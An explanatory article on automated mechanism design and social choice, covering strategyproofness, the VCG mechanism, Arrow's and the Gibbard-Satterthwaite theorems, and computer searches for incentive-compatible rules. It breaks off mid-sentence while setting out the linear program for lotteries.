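# Automated mechanism design and social choice: what computers have achieved in designing voting and allocation rules

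## What does it mean to design a voting or allocation rule?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory concerned with writing rules for joint decisions when each person affected knows something the rule's author does not. Such decisions include elections, auctions, and a town's choice of whether to build a bridge and who should pay for it. Social choice theory, an older, related field, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective choice. Its formal study goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France.

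For most of their history, mechanism design and social choice were pencil-and-paper subjects. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, defines automated mechanism design as the use of computational techniques to solve specific instances of mechanism design problems. It credits the term to the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who introduced it in the early 2000s. Researchers also use computers to prove some theorems in social choice, where a typical result is that no voting rule can meet a certain list of requirements.

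### Participants, types and rules

Every problem in the field starts with a set of participants, such as voters or bidders, and a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each participant has a type, the private information that determines how much they value each outcome. In an auction of one painting, the type is usually a single number, the most the bidder would pay. In an election, it is a ranking of the candidates.

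A mechanism, or rule, is a function that takes the preferences each participant reports and returns an outcome, plus a payment for each participant where the setting allows payments. It has to rely on reports because nobody can observe people's preferences directly.

A preference profile lists every voter's ranking of the candidates. A voting rule must specify an outcome for every possible profile. Even with three voters and three candidates, there are 216 profiles, because each voter can rank the candidates in six ways.

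A voting rule can be a social choice function, which returns one winner for every profile of voters' rankings, or a social welfare function, which returns a full ranking of the candidates. In an example from Shah and Micha's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Game Theory & Mechanism Design*, three voters rank three candidates *a-b-c*, *c-a-b* and *b-a-c*. The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place, so *a* has 4 points, *b* has 3 and *c* has 2. It therefore returns *a* as a social choice function and the order *a*, *b*, *c* as a social welfare function.

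### Why misreporting is the central difficulty

The Borda count looks reasonable as long as the ballots are honest. Another example from Shah and Micha has three voters and four candidates, so a first place is now worth three points.

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3, honest | Voter 3, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | b | a | a |
| 2 | a | a | b | c |
| 1 | c | c | c | d |
| 0 | d | d | d | b |

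With honest ballots, *b* wins with 8 points to *a*'s 7. Voter 3 already ranks *a* first and cannot give it more points, but can lower *b*'s score to 6 by moving it from second place to last. Then *a* wins with 7, even though two of the three voters rank *b* first. This manoeuvre is usually called burying.

The result gets worse if voters 1 and 2 anticipate the trick and bury *a* in the same way, each voting *b-c-d-a*. Now *b* and *c* tie for first place with 6 points each, so *c* could win on a tie-break even though all three voters prefer both *a* and *b* to it. According to an often-repeated anecdote, Borda answered his critics that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

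Under plurality, where each voter names one candidate, voters can vote strategically by abandoning a favourite who cannot win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the 2000 US presidential election as the standard example of this. Many voters who liked Ralph Nader best voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

Auctions have the same problem. Suppose three bidders value a painting at $100, $80 and $50. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If the first bidder bids $100, she wins but gains nothing, because she pays exactly what the painting is worth to her. A bid of $81 would also win, and would leave her $19 better off. So she should bid less than $100, but how much less depends on the others' bids, which she does not know, and they are guessing about hers in turn.

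*Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's doctoral dissertation, analyses a small auction of this kind with three equilibria, or patterns of bidding in which neither bidder gains by changing strategy alone. The two bidders each value the item at 2 or 2.5 with equal probability, they may bid only 1 or 2, and a coin toss settles ties. In the first equilibrium both always bid 1, in the second both always bid 2, and in the third each bids 1 with the low value and 2 with the high one. Only the third favours the bidder who values the item more, because in the other two the bids always tie and the coin decides.

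In William Vickrey's 1961 solution, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The first bidder now bids $100, wins, pays $80 and gains $20. She cannot do better with any other bid. If the highest bid among her rivals is *p*, she ends up either with the painting at price *p* or with nothing, and a truthful bid gets her the painting exactly when it is worth more to her than *p*. If she had bid $70, she would have lost the auction and missed out on that $20. If the second bidder had bid $110, he would have won, paid $100 for a painting worth $80 to him, and lost $20. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she does not need to think about the other bidders.

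### Three conditions on a rule

The second-price auction is strategyproof: no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. To put this exactly, take a participant whose true type is *t*, any false type *s* that he or she might report, and any reports *r* by everybody else. Let *f* be the outcome that the rule selects, *p* the participant's payment, and *u*(*t*, *o*) the value of outcome *o* to type *t*. The rule is strategyproof if

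*u*(*t*, *f*(*t*, *r*)) − *p*(*t*, *r*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *f*(*s*, *r*)) − *p*(*s*, *r*)

for every participant and every choice of *t*, *s* and *r*. Where the setting has no payments, as in voting, the terms in *p* drop out.

Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is weaker than strategyproofness. It assumes that types follow a known probability distribution and that the other participants report truthfully, and it requires only that truthful reporting be at least as good as misreporting on average over the others' types. Every strategyproof rule meets this requirement, because if truthful reporting is at least as good in every case, it is also at least as good on average.

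The difference matters in practice because people may be wrong about the distribution, or about one another. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, point out that under a strategyproof rule, telling the truth is optimal even when others lie, for example because they are irrational, and nobody needs to know any probabilities. They also expected manipulation to become more common when software reports preferences on people's behalf, because anybody can copy a manipulating program once an expert has written it.

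The remaining condition, individual rationality, requires that no participant be worse off for having joined. Without it, a seller could charge losing bidders a large fee, and bidders would not take part. Like truthfulness, it has a strict form, which holds in every case, and a looser form, which holds only on average given the participant's own type.

### The revelation principle

A designer could in principle invent any procedure, including several rounds of bidding, coded messages, or votes about votes. The revelation principle, which several economists and philosophers established between 1973 and 1979, makes most of this variety irrelevant. For any equilibrium that strategic participants reach under any rule, there is a rule under which they simply report their types, truth-telling is best, and the outcomes and payments are the same.

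The proof uses a simulation, in which a layer of software sits between the participants and the old rule. Each participant tells the software their type, and the software makes the move a participant of that type would have made in the old equilibrium. Nobody has a reason to lie to the software, since a lie would only make it play the old game badly on the liar's behalf. Conitzer's dissertation compares this to proxy bidding on eBay, where a buyer enters a maximum and the site does the bidding.

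The new rule is truthful only in the sense that the old equilibrium supports. Suppose that in the tiny auction above, software plays the third equilibrium for the bidders, entering a bid of 1 for anyone who reports the low value and 2 for anyone who reports the high one. A bidder with the high value of 2.5 who reports honestly expects to gain 0.5 against a low-value rival and 0.25 against a high-value one. If she reports the low value instead, she expects 0.75 and 0. When the two values are equally likely, both reports average 0.375, so honesty is as good as lying and the rule is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible. But it is not strategyproof, because she would lie if she knew that her rival had the low value. Lying would also be better if low values were a little more common. If 60 per cent of bidders had the low value, honesty would average 0.40 and lying 0.45.

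The designer can therefore limit the search to rules under which truth-telling is best. Suppose there are two participants with two possible types each and three outcomes, with no payments and no randomness. A rule assigns one outcome to each of the four combinations of reports, so there are 81 possible rules, and a rule is strategyproof if it satisfies eight inequalities. Computers handle finite problems of this kind well, and with randomised outcomes the problem becomes a linear program. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) notes that the designer also no longer has to work out how people will behave under each candidate rule, because the constraints guarantee that they will tell the truth.

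The principle assumes that people always find their best strategy, and if the old rule had several equilibria, it guarantees only that one of them is preserved. Reporting a complete type can also be hard when there are many outcomes to value, and a procedure with several rounds may need far less communication. Sellers also sometimes prefer a rule that is not truthful. Google moved its advertising auctions to a first-price format in 2019 because, it said, bidders would find the simple format more transparent.

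### The VCG mechanism

Vickrey's auction sells one item. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to any decision in which money can change hands, and the result is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It first chooses the outcome with the highest total welfare, which is the sum of the participants' reported values. It then charges each participant the loss that he or she causes the others. This loss is the highest total welfare the others could have had without that participant, minus their total welfare under the chosen outcome.

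Take a government selling two radio licences, north and south, to three bidders, with values in millions. Bidder 1 wants both or nothing.

| Bidder | Wants | Value | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total under the chosen outcome | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both licences | 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | north | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | south | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The licences go to bidders 2 and 3 because splitting them yields a total value of 13, against 10 for selling both to bidder 1. Without bidder 2, the best allocation would give both licences to bidder 1, for a total of 10. With bidder 2 present, the other bidders get 6, all of which goes to bidder 3. Bidder 2 therefore pays the difference, 4, and by the same reasoning bidder 3 pays 3.

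In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Noam Nisan proves that every such rule is strategyproof. Bidder 2 ends up with 7 − (10 − 6), which equals (7 + 6) − 10. The first part, 7 + 6, is the total welfare of the chosen outcome, and the second part, 10, depends only on what the others report. Bidder 2 can therefore influence only the first part. He wants it to be as large as possible, and the rule maximizes it if he tells the truth. With one item for sale, the rule reduces to the second-price auction. When nobody places a negative value on any outcome, the rule is also individually rational.

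The example also shows the mechanism's weaknesses. The government collects only 7, although bidder 1 would have paid up to 10, because the rule maximises welfare, not revenue. The rule also protects only against bidders who lie alone. If bidders 2 and 3 agree to report 10 each, they get the licences for nothing. In other settings the payments do not balance. Suppose a seller values a house at 3 and a buyer values it at 5. Under the natural VCG payments, the buyer pays 3 and the seller receives 5, so an outsider has to supply the missing 2.

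Some of this results from requiring strategyproofness. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that no strategyproof rule can always choose the welfare-maximising outcome and have the payments sum to zero. A rule can do both if it only has to be Bayes-Nash incentive compatible. The construction also needs money. It assumes that people value money independently of everything else about the outcome, which Conitzer and Sandholm call "quite unrealistic", and they add that payments would not be politically feasible in many votes. Without payments, the designer is constrained by the impossibility theorems of social choice.

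### Designing a rule, running it, and having a computer find it

Vickrey designed his auction by hand, and a proof covers every possible set of bids, so anyone can use the rule without knowing anything about the bidders beforehand. In 1981 Roger Myerson similarly derived a recipe for a seller who wants the most revenue from a single item, which takes the distribution of the bidders' values as input. Work of this kind has stalled on harder cases. Curry and colleagues write that almost nothing is known analytically about revenue-maximising strategyproof auctions of several items to several bidders, even when a bidder's value for a bundle is just the sum of the values of its items.

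Running a rule can also take a lot of computing, but it doesn't produce a new rule. Nisan's example is a network whose links belong to different owners, each with a private cost for carrying a message. To apply the VCG mechanism, a computer must find the cheapest route and then, for each link on it, the cheapest route that avoids that link. If the cheapest route costs 10, one of its links costs 3, and the cheapest route without that link costs 12, the link's owner receives 12 − (10 − 3) = 5. The field that studies how to compute such results quickly is called algorithmic mechanism design, which is easily confused with automated mechanism design.

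In automated mechanism design, as Conitzer and Sandholm formulated it in 2002, a computer designs the rule. The input is a list of participants, their possible types, the probability of each type and an objective such as total welfare. The output is the rule that scores best on the objective among all those that give participants no incentive to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm saw several advantages over general rules designed by hand. The method works where VCG's assumptions about money fail, and it may find a better rule for the case at hand. It may even get around an impossibility theorem, since the rule has to work only for preferences that can occur.

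All of this computing happens before anyone reports their type. For two participants with two types each, the finished rule is a table with four rows, and running it means looking up the row that matches the reports. But the table is designed for that one setting. If the probabilities change, it may no longer be the best rule. If a participant has a type that was not on the list, the table has no row for it, and the designer has to run the search again.

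## What do the theorems of Arrow and Gibbard and Satterthwaite rule out?

Three voters rank three alternatives. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, and so does C against A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle. Three voters can rank three alternatives in 216 possible combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle.

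Whoever sets the agenda can exploit a cycle, because the alternative that enters last wins. If the voters first choose between A and B and then put the winner up against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular voting rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a rule ought to meet and asked which rules meet them.

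### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's conditions apply to social welfare functions. The collective ranking that such a rule returns may contain ties, but it has to be consistent: if it puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it must put *x* above *z*. In their modern form, the other conditions are these:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule returns a ranking for every possible preference profile.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
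- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter orders *x* and *y*, and not on where anybody places a third alternative.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all of these conditions.

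Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. Suppose Condorcet's three ballots change to B-A-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. Alternative B has moved on every ballot, but each voter still orders A and C as before, so an independent rule must do the same. The Borda count violates independence, because in the last section's example burying *b* did not change any voter's order of *a* and *b*, yet *a* overtook *b*.

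Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, takes a rule that meets every condition except the last and finds its dictator.

The proof starts with an alternative *b* that every voter ranks either first or last, possibly with half the voters on each side. The collective ranking must then put *b* first or last too. Suppose instead that it put some *a* at or above *b* and some other *c* at or below *b*. Now let every voter move *c* above *a*. Since *b* is at one end of each ballot, they can do this without changing anyone's order of *a* and *b* or of *b* and *c*. By independence, the collective ranking still has *a* at or above *b* and *b* at or above *c*, and therefore *a* at or above *c*. But every voter now prefers *c* to *a*, so unanimity requires *c* above *a*, which is a contradiction.

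The next step is to find a pivotal voter. At first every voter ranks *b* last, so *b* is also last in the collective ranking. The voters then move *b* from last place to first, one at a time. Once all of them have done so, *b* must be first in the collective ranking. Some voter's move must therefore be the first to lift *b* from the bottom of the collective ranking, and by the previous step it must lift *b* straight to the top. This voter is the pivot. The table shows a case with three voters in which voter 2 is the pivot. Profile I shows the rankings just before her move, and profile II shows them just after it.

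| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 (pivot) | Voter 3 | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | b-a-c | a-c-b | c-a-b | b last |
| II | b-a-c | b-a-c | c-a-b | b first |
| III | b-c-a | a-b-c | c-a-b | a-b-c |

In profile III the pivot ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, while both of the others prefer *c* to *a*. Everybody orders *a* and *b* as in profile I, where the collective ranking put *b* last, so it again puts *a* above *b*. Everybody orders *b* and *c* as in profile II, where the collective ranking put *b* first, so it again puts *b* above *c*. It must therefore put *a* above *c*, although only the pivot prefers *a* to *c*. By independence, the position of *b* does not affect the collective order of *a* and *c*. So the collective ranking orders *a* and *c* as the pivot does at every profile, and the same argument works for any pair that does not include *b*.

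The proof must still cover pairs that include *b*, such as *a* and *b*. Repeating the argument with *c* in the role of *b* yields a voter who dictates the order of every pair without *c*, including *a* and *b*. This voter must be the pivot, because the collective order of *a* and *b* flipped between profiles I and II, and only the pivot's ballot changed. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, later wrote out two of Geanakoplos's proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

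### What each condition does

Each condition in the list excludes some rule that meets all the rest. A rule that copies one voter's ballot violates only the condition against dictators. A rule that always returns the alphabetical order has no dictator and satisfies independence, but it ignores unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority voting meets the other conditions but returns no ranking when majority preferences form a cycle.

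Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking helps little. Gibbard studied rules that must produce consistent strict preferences but not consistent ties, so *x* may tie with *y* and *y* with *z* while *x* beats *z*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports his finding that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each veto any strict preference that goes against their own.

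With only two alternatives, majority rule meets all the conditions, because cycles need at least three. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for two alternatives that treats voters equally, treats alternatives equally and always responds to a gain in support, so that one extra vote breaks a tie.

Whether a rule must handle every possible preference profile also depends on the case. Arrow noted that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule for dividing goods among them never has to deal with someone who wants less.

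In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued from Arrow's theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent, and this reading is still common. The theorem alone does not support it. Maskin (2024) observes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that virtually every rule in use or under study satisfies unrestricted preferences, unanimity and the absence of a dictator. Plurality and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, both do, with a minor exception involving candidates whom nobody ranks first. These rules lack only independence. Riker's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that a voting method without independence cannot express what the people want.

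### Is independence a reasonable demand?

The strongest practical argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries and invented numbers.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |

Under plurality, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had instead ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have won with 60 per cent. No voter's order of Trump and Kasich differs between the two cases, so an independent rule has to rank the two men the same way in both. Any sensible rule puts Kasich ahead in the second case, so a sensible rule that is also independent must put him ahead in the first.

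Arrow's other arguments for independence have held up less well. He imagined that a candidate dies after the ballots are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead one. Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions. In the story, the list of available candidates changes but nobody's preferences do, whereas independence compares profiles in which preferences differ. Arrow also argued that a rule should use only observable preferences, and that preferences about unavailable alternatives cannot be observed. Gerry Mackie replied that it makes sense to rank Bush and Gore in the 2000 presidential election without asking what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but that independence also forbids asking what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and about whom preferences were as easy to observe as any.

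Mark Fleurbaey objects on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they would feel if they swapped baskets. The swap is a third alternative, so an independent rule cannot use preferences about it when comparing this division with another.

Maskin objects that independence discards evidence about how strongly people feel. In one of his examples, 45 per cent of voters rank *x-z-y* and 55 per cent rank *y-x-z*. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the Borda count gives *x* 245 points per hundred voters, *y* 210 and *z* 145. If the first group changes its ranking to *x-y-z*, *y* rises to 255 and passes *x*. This violates independence, but Maskin thinks the change of winner is reasonable, because a voter who places *z* between *x* and *y* probably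 sees a wider gap between *x* and *y* than one who ranks them next to each other. He proves that this holds on average if, before the ballots come in, an observer has no reason to expect the voter to value any of the three alternatives differently from the others.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The collective order of *x* and *y* may change only if some voter changes their order or the number of alternatives between them. The economics blog post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) suggests calling this "middle" independence. The condition still blocks the spoiler in the primary, since no supporter of Rubio places him between Kasich and Trump. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with unrestricted preferences, May's three requirements, continuity, and a mild requirement about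 merging groups of voters who agree on the whole ranking. The additional requirements matter because the weaker condition alone allows other rules, which *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines.

Maskin's case is persuasive if ballots are honest, because the spoiler argument supports only his weaker condition and full independence discards real information. But a voter can also create a wide gap between *a* and *b* on a ballot by burying *b*. Iain McLean, a historian of voting theory, defends independence for this reason: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where I stands for independence.

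Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. Suppose each voter grades every alternative on a scale such as excellent, good, acceptable and poor, and the rule orders the alternatives by their median grade. This rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, because the order of *x* and *y* depends only on the grades that *x* and *y* receive. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki based a voting method called majority judgment on this idea. Arrow accepted the point late in life, and said in a 2012 interview that letting voters call candidates good or bad "changes the nature of voting". This approach depends on voters meaning roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if their standards may differ widely, a closely related impossibility result holds.

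### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently settled whether any voting rule can prevent strategic voting, which Arrow's argument did not address. Their theorem concerns social choice functions, which choose a single winner. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three alternatives can win, each at some profile, then it is dictatorial, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners, whatever the others report.

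The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that under any non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners, some voter can gain by misreporting for at least one profile of preferences. It leaves open how often this happens. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues partly answered this by proving that, with three alternatives, a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners. Whether voters can work out which misreport will succeed is a separate computational question.

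A property called monotonicity links strategyproofness to Arrow's theorem. A rule is monotonic if a winning alternative *a* still wins after some voters change their ballots, as long as no alternative that was below *a* on a ballot moves above it. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) includes a short proof that strategyproof rules are monotonic. Suppose that one voter makes a change of this kind, from ranking *L* to ranking *M*, and the winner switches from *a* to *b*. If *L* is her true ranking, she must prefer *a* to *b*, or she would gain by reporting *M*. So *b* is below *a* in *L*, and it is still below *a* in *M*. But then a voter whose true ranking is *M* would gain by reporting *L*, because that makes *a* win again, so the rule is not strategyproof.

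Monotonicity in turn implies a form of unanimity. If *a* wins at some profile, it still wins after every voter moves it to first place, and it keeps winning however they rearrange the alternatives below it. So *a* wins whenever every voter ranks it first.

Reny then proves that a monotonic rule of this kind is dictatorial, and prints the proof beside a proof of Arrow's theorem. Both proofs begin with a profile in which everybody ranks *a* first and *b* last. One voter after another then raises *b*, one place at a time. Until *b* passes *a* on somebody's ballot, *a* stays the winner, or stays first in the collective ranking, because of monotonicity in Reny's proof and independence in Arrow's. When *b* passes *a* on a particular voter's ballot, *b* replaces *a* as the winner, or rises above it in the collective ranking. Both proofs then use nearly the same profiles to show that this voter is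 a dictator. Reny concludes that the theorems' "logical underpinnings are in fact identical". Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò have since derived both theorems from a single principle in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*.

Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem. He started from a strategyproof rule and built a collective ranking out of it. To compare *x* and *y*, he moved both to the top of every ballot, kept each voter's order of the two, and checked which one won. He showed that for a strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners, these comparisons form a consistent ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

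The construction also gives a quick test for familiar rules. Plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting all elect the majority's choice between *x* and *y* when those two fill the top two places on every ballot. For Condorcet's three ballots, these pairwise comparisons form a cycle. A strategyproof rule cannot produce a cycle, so all three rules can be manipulated.

### Two alternatives, or alternatives on a line

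Majority rule between two alternatives is strategyproof, because voting for the one a voter likes less can only help it win. It stays strategyproof if the ballot lists more alternatives but the rule ignores all but two fixed ones, which is why the theorem requires at least three possible winners, not just three alternatives on the ballot.

A more useful exception arises when the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose five councillors must decide how many hours a week the town library will open, and their favourite numbers are 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60. Under the median rule, each councillor names a number and the middle one wins, which here is 30.

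The councillor who wants 45 hours would like a higher result, but if she reports 60 or 100, the middle number is still 30. If she reports 25, the result falls to 25, which is worse for her. Similarly, the councillor who wants 10 can't lower the result by reporting a smaller number, and the one who wants 30 already has what he wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting. If the average were used instead, the result would be 33, and the councillor who wants 45 could exaggerate by reporting 105, which would raise the average to exactly 45.

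Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative. In the library vote, 30 hours beats any higher number because three councillors want 30 or fewer, and any lower number because three want 30 or more. Preferences in Maskin's primary are also single-peaked, on a line that runs from Trump through Kasich to Rubio, and the median voter supports Kasich.

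With an even number of voters, majority voting can fail to rank the options consistently. If one voter ranks C-A-B and another B-C-A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. In 1980, Hervé Moulin solved this by adding phantom voters, whose ballots the rule's designer fixes in advance. Different phantom ballots give different strategyproof rules. If four phantoms all ask for zero hours, the middle of the nine numbers is 10, the lowest that any councillor proposed. A town could use this rule if it wants to open the library only for as long as everyone agrees to.

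The restriction is strong, because candidates differ in more than one respect and voters may not agree on how to line them up. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a common line. The VCG mechanism also relies on restricted preferences, because of its assumption about money.

### Lotteries and ties

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that the voting rule does not use chance. Suppose an official puts all the ballots in a hat, draws one and elects the candidate ranked first on it. No voter can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then its first choice wins. This rule is called random dictatorship, although no one voter always decides the outcome.

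*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) considers rules that turn ranked ballots without ties into a probability for each alternative. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise his or her expected utility by casting a false ballot. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or lets only two fixed alternatives win. For example, one strategyproof rule draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. But if all voters rank *a-b-c* and the draw picks *b* and *c*, then *b* wins although everybody prefers *a*.

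If a strategyproof rule must never elect an alternative that everybody ranks below some other, it must be a random dictatorship, though the voters need not have equal chances of being drawn. Random dictatorship can never elect a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose that half the voters rank *a-c-b* and the other half *b-c-a*, and each values the favourite at 1, *c* at 0.9 and the remaining alternative at 0. Drawing a ballot gives every voter 0.5 on average, whereas electing *c* would give every voter 0.9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that never passes over a lottery everyone would prefer must be an outright dictatorship. He called mixtures of the two kinds "grossly defective" as a way to make community decisions.

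Allowing ties may be another way to avoid the 1973 result. Ordinary voting rules sometimes leave several winners, and Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, point out that the result does not apply to such rules. Adding a tie-break makes it apply, but voters often cannot predict how a tie will be resolved. For example, when the House of Representatives settled the presidential election of 1824, the outcome surprised some voters more than others.

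Extending the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to rules that allow ties requires an assumption about when a voter prefers one set of tied winners to another. Optimists compare the sets by their best members, and pessimists by their worst. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2020) presents a version of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem for rules with three or more alternatives under which every alternative can be the sole winner. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners.

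Such a voter is much weaker than a dictator. If a rule declares every candidate whom anybody ranks first a winner, then all voters have this power and nobody can manipulate the rule, but it hardly decides anything. More decisive rules can be open to manipulation. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all candidates. On Condorcet's three ballots, A, B and C tie. If voter 1, whose true ranking is A-B-C, reports B-A-C, then B beats both of the others and wins alone. A pessimist would do this to avoid C, while an optimist would report truthfully in the hope that A wins. Duggan and Schwartz note that with three voters and three candidates, this rule passes a more lenient test, which counts a misreport as manipulation only if the voter would benefit from it whatever they expect about how the tie will be resolved.

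### Score and approval ballots

Gibbard's theorem of 1973 applies to score voting, in which voters give each candidate points, and approval voting, in which they tick as many candidates as they like. Supporters of these methods sometimes argue that the impossibility theorems cover only ranked ballots, but this is true only of Arrow's theorem, as the median-grade rule shows. Gibbard proved his theorem for what he called game forms, and derived the result about ranked ballots from it. A game form is any procedure without chance in which each participant chooses an action, and these actions together determine the outcome. The actions can be rankings, scores, ticks, or complete plans for an election with several rounds. Gibbard showed that if at least three outcomes are possible, and every participant always has an action that is best whatever the others do, then one participant can bring about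 any outcome alone.

Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on the other ballots, which she does not know. Suppose she prefers *a* to *b* to *c*. If the other ballots give *a* and *b* ten approvals each and *c* none, she should approve only *a*, because approving both *a* and *b* leaves a tie. If they give *b* and *c* ten each and *a* none, she should also approve *b*, to keep *c* out. Neither ballot contradicts her true ranking, so it would be odd to call either a lie. Gibbard's general theorem avoids this issue because, as Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a game form does not specify which action is honest.

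Maskin argues that scores are even more open to distortion than rankings, because voters have an incentive to exaggerate even when there are only two candidates. If the highest total wins, a voter who thinks one candidate deserves 6 points out of 10 and the other 5 does best to give them 10 and 0. With ranked ballots and majority rule, the same voter has no reason to lie. Combining scores or ticks with a lottery does not help much either, since *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends Gibbard's result on chance from ranked ballots to all game forms with finitely many participants, actions and alternatives.

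## How does a computer search for an incentive-compatible rule?

The impossibility theorems concern rules that must work for every preference profile. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed a method for a designer with a single setting in mind, such as one divorce or one sale of two paintings. It turns the search for the best truthful rule into a linear program.

### Programs that tuned an auction

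Researchers had already used computers to adjust auctions. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Design of Online Auction Market Mechanisms*, Cliff simulated markets in which 11 software buyers traded with 11 software sellers. The type of market depended on one number, the probability that the next price quote comes from a seller. At 0 only buyers quote, much as in an English auction, and at 1 only sellers do, much as in a Dutch flower auction. At 0.5 both sides quote equally often, as in the continuous double auction that most financial exchanges use.

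Cliff searched over this number with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate settings and breeds new ones from the best, with random changes. The algorithm also tuned eight numbers that governed how the traders learned. A setting scored well if trades happened close to the price at which supply equals demand. In one series of runs, supply and demand shifted abruptly halfway through, and the best runs settled near 0.23, meaning roughly one quote in four came from a seller. Their average error was about 3.85, against about 4.05 for the double auction. When Cliff reversed the order of the two halves, the search settled near 0.46, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

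Phelps, McBurney and colleagues, in *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, set out to evolve the pricing formula of a simulated electricity market alongside its traders' strategies, hoping that strategyproof rules would eventually emerge. Byde (2006), in *Applying Evolutionary Search to a Parametric Family of Auction Mechanisms*, searched a family of sealed-bid auctions that includes the first-price and second-price formats.

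All of this work evaluated a rule by how simulated traders behaved under it. In his dissertation, Conitzer writes that the 2002 approach differs by searching the whole space of possible rules for a setting and by requiring truthfulness outright.

### The linear program

The program takes as input finite lists of participants, types and outcomes. It also takes the value *u*(*t*, *o*) of each outcome *o* to each type *t*, and the probability of each type profile, which is a combination of one type per participant.

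The program solves for the rule itself. For each type profile and each outcome, it chooses the probability *q* that the rule selects that outcome when the participants report those types. These probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one at each profile. If the setting allows payments, the program also chooses what each participant pays at each profile.

With lotteries, the strategyproofness condition for a participant of type *t* who might report *s* while the others report *r* becomes

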